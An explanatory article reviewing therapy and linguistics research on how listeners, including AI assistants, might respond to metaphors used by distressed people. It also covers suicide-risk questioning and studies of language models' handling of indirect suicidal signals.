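# How conversational assistants should respond when distressed users describe themselves in metaphor

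## Metaphors of distress and the possible replies to them

People who are depressed, grieving or exhausted often describe themselves in metaphors, such as a flat battery, a locked room or a boat taking on water. Therapists have long had to choose how to respond to these metaphors, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now have to as well. An assistant can repeat the image, ask about it, add to it, explain it to the user or drop it. The right choice depends on what the user meant.

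In a February 2026 survey, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots* (2026) puts the share at 20% for adults under 30 and 2% for those aged 65 and over. The share can be higher among people who already use AI. In a study by the Israeli researcher Dorit Hadar Shoval, 29.3% of 584 AI users, and 47% of those in severe distress, had turned to AI for support, according to Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Israeli survey: 47% of AI users who reported severe distress turned to it for support* (2026). Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports the same results in rounded form. These surveys count people who have done this at all, and don't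 measure how often they do it or what words they use. Research on how people talk about feelings gives reason to expect metaphor in their messages.

### The parts of a metaphor

Linguists divide a metaphor into a source, which supplies the image, and a target, which the image describes. In "I'm feeling low", an example from *The journey within* (Kabrel, Tulver and Aru, 2024), the source is physical space and the target is mood. The scheme comes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people understand abstract matters through concrete ones, and that each pairing highlights some features of the target and hides others.

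An entailment of a metaphor is something the image suggests but the speaker has not said. Alwin Wagener, in an article for professional counselors, discusses the sentence "she is on fire". The speaker may mean only that she is getting a lot done. But fire is also destructive and hard to control, and the sentence doesn't show whether the speaker means to suggest that too. Replying to a metaphor is difficult largely because a listener can easily respond to an entailment the speaker never intended.

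"Low" is a conventional metaphor, so common that most people no longer notice it is one. Linguists also call such metaphors dead or frozen. A fresh metaphor is one the speaker has made up or put to a new use. A listener can still explore a conventional metaphor. Malkomsen, Røssberg and colleagues (2021), in *Digging down or scratching the surface*, imagine a patient who says she struggles to "open up" in therapy. Her therapist could ask what she means literally, such as whether she is leaving out parts of her story or hiding what she feels. Or the therapist could return to the image and ask what kind of door this is. It might be a door a burglar could come through, the door of a lion's cage, or the door of a freezer whose contents will spoil. "Open up" could therefore express a fear of what gets in, what gets out, or what goes bad. The researchers invented these doors, though, and a therapist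 who suggested them would be supplying the images for the patient.

Whether a metaphor is conventional or fresh depends on the speaker and the listener. *Literal or metaphorical?*, a paper on how people talk about bereavement and religious belief, treats adding detail to a conventional comparison as one way of making a creative one. It also distinguishes between talking about something as if it were something else, experiencing it as something else, and believing it is something else. A person who writes "there is a monster in me" could be doing any of the three.

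### One sentence with three meanings

Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "I'm a house with the lights off." Darkness is among the most common images for depression, along with heaviness, descent and entrapment, according to the review of earlier work in *Metaphor as a cognitive and relational tool for self-narrating experience of addiction* (Altavilla, Mazzaggio and colleagues, 2025). Some of the depressed patients Malkomsen and colleagues interviewed in Oslo said things like "everything is dark". The house makes the image fresh by adding rooms, a front door, and people who might live there or visit.

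The user may be worn out. On this reading, the lights stand for energy, which has run low, and nothing is wrong with the house itself. A useful reply would ease the strain, perhaps by asking about sleep or what could wait until next week.

A user who says the lights are off may also mean that they are at home and have turned the lights off so that nobody will knock. The darkness protects them, and an offer to help get the lights back on would threaten that protection. This user may want company that makes no demands, or a chance to say who they are hiding from and what those people want.

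The third possibility is that others have abandoned the user, and the lights went off because the people who used to switch them on have gone. A reply then needs to acknowledge the loss before it offers practical help.

One kindly sentence is enough to show the problem: "Maybe give yourself a quiet evening alone." It suits the worn-out user well. It gives the hiding user permission to go on hiding, which may or may not be a good thing. To the abandoned user it prescribes more of what already hurts. (The image could also carry a suicidal meaning, which calls for a check of its own.)

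A house can also stand for other things, so knowing a metaphor's source does not tell a listener its target. Kabrel and colleagues reproduce a therapy transcript in which a house stood for wasted capacity. The therapist told a client who shut off parts of their mind that this was like living in a house and locking half the doors.

### Five kinds of reply

The replies open to an assistant fall into five kinds, though a single message can mix several of them.

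| Reply | What the assistant does | Sample reply to "I'm a house with the lights off" |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Gives the user's own words back and adds nothing | "A house with the lights off." |
| Exploring | Asks the user to say more about the metaphor | "Would you tell me more about that house with the lights off?" |
| Extending | Adds new details to the user's metaphor | "Maybe there's still one small lamp on in a back room." |
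| Reinterpreting | Tells the user what the metaphor means, or offers another meaning or image in its place | "It sounds as if you've been shutting people out." |
| Answering in plain words | Leaves the image and speaks literally | "I'm sorry it's this hard. What have the last few days been like?" |

Writers on therapy often speak of "elaborating" a metaphor, which can mean either exploring it, where the person in distress supplies the new material, or extending it, where the responder does. The lamp in the sample reply is a hopeful touch that the user did not supply. It may comfort someone who is worn out, but for someone hiding from callers, a lit window shows that they are home. Reinterpreting the metaphor, as in the sample, treats the user as hiding, and a user who is simply exhausted could fairly hear that as an accusation.

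A reply's grammar is a poor guide to what kind of reply it is. "Who turned the lights off?" looks like an exploring question, but it assumes that somebody turned them off. This makes it a leading question, one that supplies or suggests part of its own answer. Replies in plain words can also carry an interpretation. Wagener gives the example of a client who says of her partner that "he is a turtle hiding in his shell". A counselor can stay with the image and ask what makes a turtle go into its shell, or respond to the message behind it and say "you feel you can't reach him". The second reply replaces the image with an interpretation that is probably right in this case but that the client did not state.

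Practising therapists describe most of these moves. Malkomsen, Røssberg and colleagues (2022), in *How therapists in cognitive behavioral and psychodynamic therapy reflect upon the use*, interviewed ten of them. One said she checks her understanding by rephrasing what the patient has said, beginning "do you mean, for example". Another seldom corrects a patient's metaphor but quietly replaces it with her own expression, which is still reinterpreting. A third extends the metaphor with a question. When patients call themselves "stuck", she asks whether they could take a tiny step to the left or move a toe. Whether clients benefit from these moves is a question for outcome research.

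### How common metaphor is

Estimates of how common metaphor is depend heavily on what researchers count. According to Wagener, the linguist Gerard Steen and colleagues (2010) found metaphorical language in 7.7% of conversation, compared with 11.8% of fiction and 18.6% of academic writing. Such figures include many metaphors that no ordinary listener would notice, such as "attacked" for "spoke harshly to".

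*Nailing Down Metaphors in CBT* (Mathieson and colleagues, 2015) provides the most direct count of metaphors in therapy. In transcripts of 48 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on present thoughts and habits, it found 31.5 metaphors per thousand words, 21.2 from therapists and 10.3 from clients. That is about 3%, less than half the rate for everyday conversation, probably because the two teams used different methods, one scoring individual words and the other marking whole stretches of talk as single metaphors. Agreement between the two raters of the therapy sessions was only adequate, and the sessions came from just 12 clients and three therapists.

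Kabrel and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying one method to several kinds of talk. They searched 2,111 therapy transcripts, 2,061 podcast episodes and a large collection of film subtitles for fixed lists of phrases. Spatial metaphors such as "going in circles" and "dead end" were more frequent in therapy than in podcasts or films, while other metaphors, such as "burden" and "emotional rollercoaster", showed no significant difference. However, the researchers drew the spatial phrases from their own reading of therapy transcripts and the rest from earlier papers and a chatbot's list of common everyday metaphors, which biased the comparison towards finding more spatial metaphors in therapy. Searching for fixed phrases also misses metaphors that people invent, such as a house with its lights off.

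The most useful evidence here is an experiment by Ortony and Fainsilber, reported in *The Role of Metaphors in Descriptions of Emotions* (1987). They asked people to describe either how they felt or what they did when they experienced emotions such as sadness, shame, pride and relief, then measured what share of the distinct ideas in each account was metaphorical. The share was 17% for feelings and 4% for actions. For feelings, it rose from 14.7% when the emotion was mild to 19.6% when it was intense. Frozen metaphors outnumbered novel ones by eight to one, but novel ones made up a larger share of the metaphors when the emotion was intense.

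These people were recalling emotions for an experiment, and they used slightly more metaphor for pleasant feelings than for unpleasant ones. Metaphor therefore seems to accompany talk about feelings in general and is not in itself a sign of distress. None of these studies tested messages typed to an assistant. If the pattern holds there, most metaphors will be familiar ones like "low" and "stuck", and the fresh ones will tend to come from users with strong feelings.

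### Why people in distress use metaphor

Ortony and Fainsilber set out three things metaphor might do for a speaker: express what literal language cannot, pack a lot into a few words, or convey how vivid an experience is. They begin their argument for the first by observing that it is easy to label a feeling "fear" but hard to describe it. To convey what a particular fear was like, a speaker can recount the events that caused it and hope the listener infers the rest, or can say that their insides felt like a butter churn.

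Writers on illness add that a metaphor can change how people relate to their condition. Drawing on earlier work, Altavilla and colleagues list three functions of metaphor: naming an inner process, giving it a particular emotional tone, and changing the person's relation to the illness so that they do not wholly identify with it. In their own study of 63 people in treatment for addiction, participants used metaphor most often when they tried to define addiction, which fits the idea that people use images when the subject is abstract. Several of the Oslo patients also seem to have gained some distance from depression this way. One said that the "monsters" inside her had lost some of their authority, and another found relief in calling depression a disease, since "in a way, it's not my fault".

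A metaphor can also worsen distress. Malkomsen and colleagues suggest that picturing depression as a tight, dark space, with oneself alone at the bottom, may deepen a patient's sense of isolation. They did not measure this effect, but the possibility is a reason for a listener to consider how the metaphor affects the person, as well as to understand it accurately.

### Who decides what the image means

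The speaker is best placed to say what a metaphor means, because only the speaker has access to the experience it describes. Listeners, even trained ones, readily fill in a meaning of their own. The clearest example is the ordinary word "tools" in the two Oslo interview studies.

Most of the 22 patients said they wanted tools from therapy. When the researchers asked therapists about the word, most of the five who practised psychodynamic therapy, which explores feelings, relationships and the past, took it to express a longing for a "quick fix". One saw it as a sign of resistance to treatment. The patients' accounts did not support these readings. A woman in psychodynamic therapy said she had got many tools, such as accepting herself and learning to ask herself the "why" questions her therapist used to ask. A woman in CBT meant something much more concrete, such as setting aside a fixed time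 of day for worrying. "Deep" caused similar misunderstandings. Some patients used it to mean painful emotion, and others the past or the unconscious, but most of the therapists assumed that patients who wanted to go deep wanted to talk about childhood or past experiences. Malkomsen and colleagues conclude that therapists should explore what patients mean by such words and not project their own readings onto them.

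This evidence is modest because the therapists were commenting on a word in an interview rather than answering a patient, the numbers are small, and neither study measured whether a wrong reading caused harm. Still, the therapists were experienced and the word was common. An assistant that receives a single line from a stranger has less information, and it can misread a new metaphor in more ways.

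An assistant can leave the meaning of a metaphor to the user even if the user doesn't know it yet. Malkomsen and colleagues think that a patient who talks through what she means by a tool may better understand what she is looking for. Similarly, the user who wrote about the house may not yet know whether they are tired, hiding or left behind, and may work it out while answering a question. If the assistant offers an explanation early, a user who is still unsure may simply accept it.

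## What therapy research shows about responding to clients' metaphors

Only a few studies have examined the effects of therapists' responses to clients' metaphors, and most are small. Some measure effects during the session, such as whether the client starts to talk with more feeling. Others use clients' later reports of the working alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Very few track symptoms to the end of treatment, which is how most people would judge whether therapy worked.

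The studies also differ in who creates the metaphor. In a thesis on the therapeutic use of metaphor, Lloyd (2015) divides the literature into metaphors created by the client, by the therapist, or by both together. Research on client-created and jointly created metaphors is most relevant to an assistant replying to "I'm a house with the lights off", because the user has already supplied the image.

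### Training therapists to use clients' metaphors

The most direct test so far is *Juicy Conceptualizations* (2017), by the New Zealand psychologist Fiona Mathieson and colleagues. They trained 12 therapists to attend to clients' metaphors and bring them into the case conceptualisation, the account that a CBT therapist and client develop together of the problem and what keeps it going. A therapist might ordinarily draw a diagram linking a client's tiredness, cancelled plans and low mood. If the client has used the metaphor of a dark house, the therapist might put the house in the middle of that diagram and ask the client where everything else belongs.

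Each therapist held two role-played sessions on video, one before the training and one after. The people playing the clients rated the alliance. An outside expert rated the quality of the sessions and of the shared conceptualisations.

After training, some of the ratings from both the "clients" and the outside expert rose significantly, but others did not. Mathieson and her co-authors later took the results to suggest that working with metaphor may help clients feel understood and so strengthen the bond.

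The study had no control group, so it can't show that the training caused the improvement. The improvement could have come from practice at role-playing, greater ease in front of the camera, or two half-days spent thinking about case conceptualisation with colleagues.

Some of the significant results could also be due to luck, because there were several measures and only 12 therapists. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, so twenty independent tests of a training programme that had no effect would yield one significant result on average.

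Finally, the clients were acting. They could judge whether a therapist seemed warm and attentive, but not whether the therapist understood their metaphors, because the distress behind those metaphors was scripted. This limits the study more than its size does, since the question for an assistant is whether it has understood what a particular person meant.

A better experiment would randomly assign therapists to a metaphor workshop or an equally long workshop on another listening skill, such as summarising, and would eventually use real clients. For now, *Juicy Conceptualizations* modestly supports the idea that attending to a client's metaphor can help a session go well. It doesn't show which part of attending helped, because the training combined noticing metaphors, talking about them and building them into a shared account.

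### When therapist and client differ in their liking for metaphor

In the same study, therapists and "clients" also completed a measure of how much they liked producing metaphors. The wider the gap between a therapist's and a "client's" scores, the lower the "client" rated the bond. *Juicy Conceptualizations* therefore suggests that working with metaphor may go best when both people like it about equally.

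The study included only 12 therapists, too few to estimate precisely how strong this relation is. It also doesn't show that the mismatch caused the weaker bond, because two people who differ in how they like to speak may differ in other ways that make conversation harder. And because it measured the gap between therapist and client, it doesn't show which kind of mismatch is associated with the weaker bond. A therapist who uses many images may tire a plain-spoken client, or a literal-minded therapist may disappoint a client who thinks in pictures.

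Still, the finding fits what some therapists reported after trying the approach with their own clients. In *Keeping metaphor in mind*, Mathieson, Jordan and colleagues (2018) followed 12 clinical psychologists for three months after the training. The psychologists named as one obstacle that some clients did not take up work with metaphors. One solution they offered was knowing that it is all right to pull back when a client doesn't respond well.

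This suggests that an assistant should treat a single metaphor as only weak evidence of how the user prefers to talk. Someone may use one because no literal wording seemed right, and then want to discuss sleep and money in ordinary words. This inference goes well beyond what 12 role-plays can show, but an assistant risks little by following it, since it can see from the next message whether the user has kept the metaphor.

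### What the training changed in practice

The psychologists in the 2018 study averaged 13 years of clinical experience, and all had used CBT for at least three years. They attended two half-day workshops, two weeks apart, with teaching, video demonstrations, small-group practice and homework. They also learned to use a list of unfinished sentences, such as "My life is like...", to invite clients to come up with their own metaphors.

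They rated themselves from 0 to 4 on five questions about metaphor before the training, immediately after it, and one and three months later. Their total scores rose after the workshops and remained higher. On individual questions, confidence in responding to metaphors was higher than before the training at both one and three months. Awareness of metaphors was significantly higher at one month but not at three. The abstract also reports more confidence in bringing metaphors into shared conceptualisations, but the results section reports no significant rise on that question.

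Between the first and third months, the psychologists reported spending more time elaborating on clients' metaphors, which in this training could mean exploring them, extending them or both. They also reported using metaphor more when drawing up conceptualisations, the skill they had practised most, but not when setting goals, solving problems or preventing relapse. Their use of metaphor doesn't seem to have spread far beyond the tasks in which they had learned it.

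Nobody checked these reports against recordings of sessions. Mathieson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, that they created the rating scales for the study, and that people who volunteer for a metaphor workshop probably already think metaphor matters. The study can show that experienced therapists find this learnable and feel more able to do it afterwards, but it didn't measure the alliance or client outcomes. Malkomsen and colleagues, the Oslo team, cite both papers as showing that this kind of training can enhance the alliance, but only the role-plays are relevant to that claim.

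The psychologists also complained that they forgot to listen for metaphors, were tired, and found the subtler ones hard to notice. One wanted a handy set of questions for helping a client say more about an image. Some therapists use such a set, called clean questions, which build on the client's own words and add as little as possible. An assistant doesn't get tired, so it will probably have different difficulties.

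### What therapists and clients do with each other's metaphors

Some studies test whether training can change how therapists respond to metaphors, while others record how they already respond. In *Metaphor response categories and distribution between therapists and clients* (2021), the linguist Dennis Tay analysed 30 hours of transcribed talk at a Chinese university counselling centre. He sorted 178 responses to metaphors into four types. A person could repeat or reject the other's metaphor, which left it undeveloped, or develop it by exploring or extending it.

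Therapists were more likely than clients to explore or reject a metaphor, while clients were more likely to repeat one. Both were equally likely to extend one. The overall difference was far larger than chance would readily produce, and the association between role and response was fairly strong (a Cramér's V of 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1).

Much of this follows from the roles of therapist and client. Asking questions is a large part of a therapist's job, and a client who repeats a therapist's phrase may be accepting it, trying it out or just being polite. The therapists' greater readiness to reject metaphors is more surprising, because much writing on therapy recommends staying with the client's image. They may think some metaphors keep a client stuck. Tay's study coded what people said to each other and did not measure how they were afterwards, so it can't show whether rejecting was wise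 or whether exploring helped. The data also came from one counselling centre, which can't represent all therapy, and one therapist-client pair's habits can account for many of the 178 responses.

The total is low, at about six responses an hour, given how frequent metaphors are in therapy. Most of them probably get no response. This is consistent with the Oslo interviews, in which most therapists told Malkomsen and colleagues that they did not actively listen for metaphors. Several were embarrassed to say so, and one said she might start after the interview.

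An assistant that takes up every metaphor a user produces would therefore behave quite unlike a therapist. The therapy literature offers no support for responding to metaphors that often, though doing so isn't necessarily wrong.

In *Therapist Participation in Metaphor Generation* (1988), the psychologists Lynne Angus and David Rennie examined how therapists and clients handle a metaphor once they take it up. They played passages from recorded sessions back to therapist and client separately and asked each what they had been thinking and feeling at the time. Some therapists worked with their clients to bring out a metaphor's associations and arrive at a shared meaning. Others relied on their own understanding of the image, and then they and their clients could go on using the same words while meaning different things.

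That second pattern is hard to detect from outside. In a transcript, a therapist might mention "the wall", the client might agree, and the conversation might move on, even though each pictured a different wall. A researcher can learn that they misunderstood each other only by asking them both. This is why it is useful to ask clients directly, as Brian Rasmussen did in his study of how clients experienced their therapists' metaphors (2000). But such studies cover few people, rely on memory and can't show whether a misunderstanding affected recovery.

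A more recent systematic review, *Research Review of Psychotherapists' Use of Metaphors* (McMullen and Tay, 2023), found few empirical studies. These also suggested that when therapist and client elaborate a metaphor together, the client tends to do better within the session, especially in cognitive engagement (how actively the client thinks about what they are discussing).

Joint elaboration of a metaphor tends to accompany client engagement, but it may not cause it. A client who is already thinking hard is a better partner for developing a metaphor, so the engagement may come first. Joint elaboration also includes both exploring a metaphor and extending it, so the finding doesn't justify a therapist or an assistant adding details freely. In Angus and Rennie's study, the better exchanges seem to differ from the worse ones in whether the client had a say in the meaning.

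### Whether speaking in metaphor deepens a session

Two studies suggest that an assistant should not treat a fresh metaphor as a sign that the user is ready to explore their feelings more deeply. Some of the enthusiasm for metaphor rests on the idea that clients who use it are getting closer to their feelings.

In her McGill University thesis, *The role of client-generated metaphors on in-session therapeutic processes*, Rowat (2006) tested the idea using 47 transcripts of sessions with trainee counsellors. She picked one client metaphor at random from each transcript. Trained raters then used the Experiencing Scale to score the metaphor, one client statement before it, and one after it. The scale runs from talking about events as an outsider might, through describing feelings, to examining those feelings and reaching a new understanding of them.

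Clients' scores for depth of experience did not differ significantly just before, during and just after their use of a metaphor. With 47 clients, the study could have missed a small difference. Scoring only one remark on either side of a metaphor could also have missed a later effect, since a client might need several minutes to explore an image. But a large, immediate effect would probably have shown up.

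In Stuart's (1997) study of psychodynamic therapy, as reported by Malkomsen and colleagues, ratings on a similar scale sometimes rose when patients used novel figurative language but more often fell. Psychodynamic therapists could explain the drop by saying that patients can hide behind an image. But a patient may also use a striking phrase to sum up a painful subject before moving on from it, in which case the phrase would accompany the drop without causing it.

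These results need not conflict with Ortony and Fainsilber's experiment, in which people used more metaphor for intense feelings than for mild ones, because the strength of a feeling is different from depth of experiencing. A client who says "I'm drowning in sadness", one of Rowat's examples, reports intense sadness but has not yet begun to examine it.

Neither result is about responding to metaphors. Rowat compared what clients said before and after a metaphor, regardless of what the counsellor did with it, and most of the metaphors may have gone unnoticed. Her null result therefore counts against the assumption that a metaphor helps by itself, but not against exploring it. If there is a benefit, it must come from what follows the metaphor.

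### How two schools of therapy react

How therapists respond to a client's metaphor depends partly on their training. The two groups of Oslo therapists differed most clearly in whose metaphors they cared about. The CBT therapists tended to think of their own. One, asked about listening for patients' metaphors, laughed and said she had "mostly been concerned with my own". Most of the CBT therapists had a stock of metaphors from their clinical training, such as the "worry-train" that patients should not board and the "dark depression glasses" through which everything looks bleak. They used these to explain ideas and make them easy to remember.

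Recordings partly support this. In an earlier study that the Oslo team cites, Mathieson and colleagues found that when CBT therapists started a burst of metaphor, they were more likely to return to one of their own metaphors than to one of the client's.

The psychodynamic therapists paid more attention to what patients brought, especially the feelings in it. One treated a man who called himself a doormat because people exploited him. She wondered what the doormat stood for, and as they talked about it, they came to his relationships with people who had abused him as a child. She said the metaphor more or less disappeared once they found the actual words. Another therapist, whose patient had called his mother a horse-fly, told him she "felt a bit sore" when he used the word.

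These responses are skilful but not neutral. The first uses the metaphor to reach another subject, and an assistant that copied it might steer a user who was complaining about a demanding manager towards their childhood. The second tells the patient how his image affected the listener, so an assistant that copied it would be claiming to have a feeling.

The schools also disagreed, sometimes strongly, about particular images. Several patients in the earlier Oslo study had described depression as a monster or a voice inside them. CBT therapists mostly welcomed this because it lets patients see the illness as separate from themselves, and one said she "loved" it when patients spoke of the depression talking. Some psychodynamic therapists disliked it for the same reason. They saw it as a way of disowning part of oneself, and one said it is "easier to blame the depression".

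"Depth" irritated some of the CBT therapists, who heard in it a claim that their therapy was shallow, but the psychodynamic therapists had no complaint about it. "Tools" suited most of the CBT therapists, though one said she got anxious when patients demanded tools and thought "I don't have any tools!" A psychodynamic therapist said "I'm not a carpenter" and felt that the word reduced her role.

CBT therapists rarely corrected unhelpful metaphors, whereas many psychodynamic therapists had tried to change one. One worried about a patient who kept saying he was a burnt child or a wounded animal. She thought the image was accurate and explained something, but could become "a pillow to rest on" and an excuse for not moving. Another imagined a patient with anorexia saying, "I have to starve that monster inside me". He called the sentence a gift because he and the patient could discuss whether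 it was a good way to think and what the alternatives were.

One experienced therapist can therefore encourage the same sentence that another treats with suspicion, for reasons that have more to do with the therapist's theory than with the patient. But Malkomsen and colleagues found no major difference between patients randomly assigned to the two treatments in how they spoke of depression as a disease or an opponent.

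Ten interviews can't establish how the two schools differ in general, and they relied on therapists' descriptions of their own work. But the treatment manuals suggest the contrast isn't just chance. The CBT manual for the Oslo project mentions metaphor as one way for therapists to reflect a patient's feelings back. The psychodynamic manual treats the ability to think in metaphor as a sign that a patient will do well in exploratory therapy.

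The therapists agreed more about using metaphor as a shared language. One patient showed her psychodynamic therapist a picture of a bedraggled bird taking a "stupid walk" with its "stupid mental illness". After that, she could say she was out on her stupid walk again and they both knew what she meant. A CBT therapist described the same benefit in general terms. The phrase worked because the patient had chosen it and kept choosing to use it. An assistant could do something similar within a conversation, or across several if it remembers them, provided it waits for the user to bring the phrase back.

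### Successful and unsuccessful cases

In 1989, the Canadian psychologist Linda McMullen made three comparisons of clients' figurative language in successful and unsuccessful cases of psychotherapy. Unlike the research described so far, her study followed clients to the end of treatment. In the successful cases, clients developed a central metaphorical theme tied to the main issues of the therapy.

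Levitt, Korman and Angus (2000) compared two treatments for depression, one with a good outcome and one with a poor outcome. Both clients spoke of being burdened, but only the client with the good outcome moved over time from talking about carrying the burden to talking about unloading it.

There are too few cases to tell whether helping clients develop a metaphor makes them better. Only a client who is recovering has something new to say about the burden, so the metaphor may change because the client has improved, without contributing to the improvement. The successful clients may also have had milder problems or better therapists. If the change in metaphor is only a result of recovery, an assistant that prompts a user to imagine setting the burden down will get the user to talk like someone who is recovering without helping them recover.

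Single cases show how tempting it is to believe that a metaphor helped a client. *When Skill and Wisdom Merge* (McMullen, 2018) discusses two treatments by the therapist Sam Hamburg, who had asked a client he calls Margie to do a jigsaw puzzle only to build her confidence. When she brought it to a session and they worked on it together on the floor, he came to see it as a metaphor for how she gave up on anything unfamiliar. Hamburg admits that he believes the puzzle helped, though he can't say so for certain.

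The second client, Amy, was in pain and spoke of a little creature inside her. While she was under hypnosis, Hamburg extended her metaphor by suggesting that the creature was getting smaller. He also added his own, in which her pain was a metronome slowing down. Amy's treatment was partly successful, but we can't tell from the case whether the creature metaphor contributed. McMullen finds both accounts believable, partly because Hamburg reports what failed. She argues that a move in therapy can be valuable to the therapist and client even when nobody can link it to the outcome.

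### Alliance, symptoms and harm

McMullen reviewed the research on metaphor in therapy in 2008 and restated her conclusions in a 2018 commentary. Practitioners had made expansive claims about what metaphor could do for clients, but the empirical findings were varied and sometimes contradictory, and one could "conclude very little" from them about metaphor and the outcome of therapy. Her later review with Tay found benefits within sessions, but little can still be concluded about symptoms.

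Advocates sometimes argue that attending to metaphors strengthens the alliance between therapist and client, and that a strong alliance predicts a good outcome. The second claim has far more evidence. Flückiger and colleagues (2018) pooled some 300 studies and found a correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome, so alliance statistically accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcome. The first claim rests mainly on the 12 therapists and their acted clients. Even if attending to metaphors does improve the alliance with real clients, the implied effect on symptoms would be small, and nobody has measured it.

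There is even less evidence about harm. None of these studies set out to count clients whom a therapist's handling of a metaphor had hurt, confused or driven away, so the lack of reported harm isn't reassuring. The closest thing to a measured harm is the weaker bond between people with different tastes for metaphor. The studies also point to two other plausible ways harm could arise, though they give no rate for either. Angus and Rennie's mismatched meanings show one, and the psychodynamic therapist's "pillow" suggests the other, in which a therapist goes along with an image that helps a patient avoid change.

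The harms are harder to judge and the benefits less certain with assistants than in therapy. A therapist who misreads a metaphor can see the client's reaction or hear about it the following week, but a user who feels misread by an assistant may close the window without saying why.

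## Finding out what the metaphor means and whether it signals danger

"I'm a house with the lights off" can also be about death. English speakers have long pictured life as a light and dying as the light going out. Before killing Desdemona, Shakespeare's Othello says "Put out the light, and then put out the light", meaning first the lamp and then her life. A user who makes the same association may mean that they feel dead inside, that they wish they were dead, or that they intend to kill themselves. These meanings differ greatly in urgency.

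An assistant has to find out whether the user is in danger before it decides how to respond to the metaphor. A tired person and a suicidal person can use the same words, so the assistant has to read the metaphor alongside the rest of the conversation and, if the danger is still unclear, ask the user.

### Asking about the image or asking about suicide

A question about the image, such as "Would you tell me more about that house?", lets the user explain the meaning and works whatever the metaphor means. But the user can answer in the same metaphor. "It's quiet, and nobody will notice when it's gone" is more worrying than the original line, but it still doesn't establish whether the user is thinking about suicide. If the assistant kept asking about the house, the two could discuss someone's death for several turns without either of them mentioning it directly.

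The alternative is to ask plainly:

> "I'm not sure what the lights being off means for you, so I want to ask directly. Are you thinking about killing yourself?"

Mental Health First Aid, a programme that trains members of the public to help people in distress, recommends similarly direct wording. The first question on the Columbia scale, which many clinicians use to screen for suicide risk, is whether the person has wished to be dead or to fall asleep and not wake up. The second is whether they have had actual thoughts of killing themselves. Someone who says their lights are off might well answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

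An assistant can ask the plain question and still let the user decide what the metaphor means. The question raises a subject the user hasn't mentioned, but it is about the user's safety and makes no claim about the image. The user can say no, and the house still means whatever they say it means. An assistant that said "It sounds as if you're telling me you want to die" would be telling the user what they meant.

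Small changes in wording can make answers to a question about suicide less reliable. McCabe and colleagues (2017) studied recordings of psychiatric outpatient visits and found that about three quarters of the questions about suicide were phrased as though the answer would be no, as in "no thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients were more likely to deny suicidal thoughts when psychiatrists asked this way. "Hurting yourself" is also a poor substitute for "killing yourself", because many people injure themselves without wanting to die.

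A user who denies suicidal thoughts may still be in danger. Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003) examined the records of psychiatric inpatients who had died by suicide. Of the 50 whose last statements about suicidal thoughts were known, 78% had denied having any. Because the study included only people who died, the figure doesn't show how often a denial is false, and most people who say no are probably telling the truth. But an assistant should ask again if the user later says something more alarming.

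### Whether asking about suicide causes harm

A randomised trial by Gould and colleagues (2005) is the best-known test of the common worry that asking about suicide will put the idea into someone's head. It involved 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Half answered a survey that included questions about suicide, and the other half answered the same survey without them. Two days later, the students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than the others. Among students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before, those who had been asked seemed slightly better off.

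Later reviews support the same conclusion. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 papers on adults and adolescents and found none in which asking about suicide led to a statistically significant rise in suicidal thoughts. DeCou and Schumann (2018) pooled the results of such studies and also found no significant harm. Another meta-analysis, by Blades and colleagues (2018), found small reductions in suicidal thoughts among people asked about suicide. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) relies on the 2014 review but claims only that asking is harmless in clinical settings.

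In the studies on asking about suicide, the questions came from a researcher, clinician or questionnaire, often with help available nearby. None was a randomized trial of people who had just typed a metaphor to an assistant. The studies measured suicidal thoughts and distress, so they could miss a user who feels misread and stops talking without becoming distressed or suicidal. An assistant that asks plainly is still unlikely to plant the idea of suicide. The more realistic risk is that the user stops talking, and that depends a good deal on how the assistant asks.

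### How models handle indirect signs of suicide risk

Models seem to have improved more at handling explicit statements about suicide than at noticing indirect ones. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with a Stanford laboratory, and reported that they had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content but consistently failed to recognise teenagers' mental health conditions.

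*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for indirect language. The researchers started from patterns that psychologists associate with suicide risk, such as linking oneself with death or seeing one failure as total failure. They combined these with troubles such as unemployment or bereavement and had a language model write texts that hinted at suicidal thoughts without stating them. For example, a text might replace an explicit thought of death with "staring at a blank screen" after a factory closure. Two people checked each text and kept it only if both thought it expressed suicidal ideation. The resulting dataset, DeepSuiMind, has 1,308 texts.

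The researchers gave them to eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B (from 2023), Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (2024), and DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it (January 2025). GPT-4 then judged the replies. It could rate a reply suitable only if the reply avoided worsening the user's feelings, went beyond general reassurance, and encouraged the user to seek help from other people. The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% for the larger Llama model to 86% for Gemini. GPT-4 scored 20% of the smaller Llama model's replies low enough to count as harmful, compared with about 1% of the smaller DeepSeek model's.

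These figures don't measure detection directly. A model might recognise the danger and reply badly, or reply acceptably without recognising it because it recommends a therapist to everybody. All the texts were meant to be suicidal, so the test can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm. A language model wrote the texts, and each was about 250 tokens (words or parts of words) long, which gave far more context than one line about a house.

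Li and colleagues also tried first warning each model that the person had been "expressing existential concerns about purpose, belonging, and meaning" and that it should respond carefully. Harmful replies became rarer for seven of the eight models, but suitable replies also became rarer for six of them. DeepSeek-R1's share of suitable replies fell from 61% to 34%. The drop in suitable replies may be partly because the warning never mentioned suicide. Still, a model told to be careful may avoid harmful replies but fail to give useful ones.

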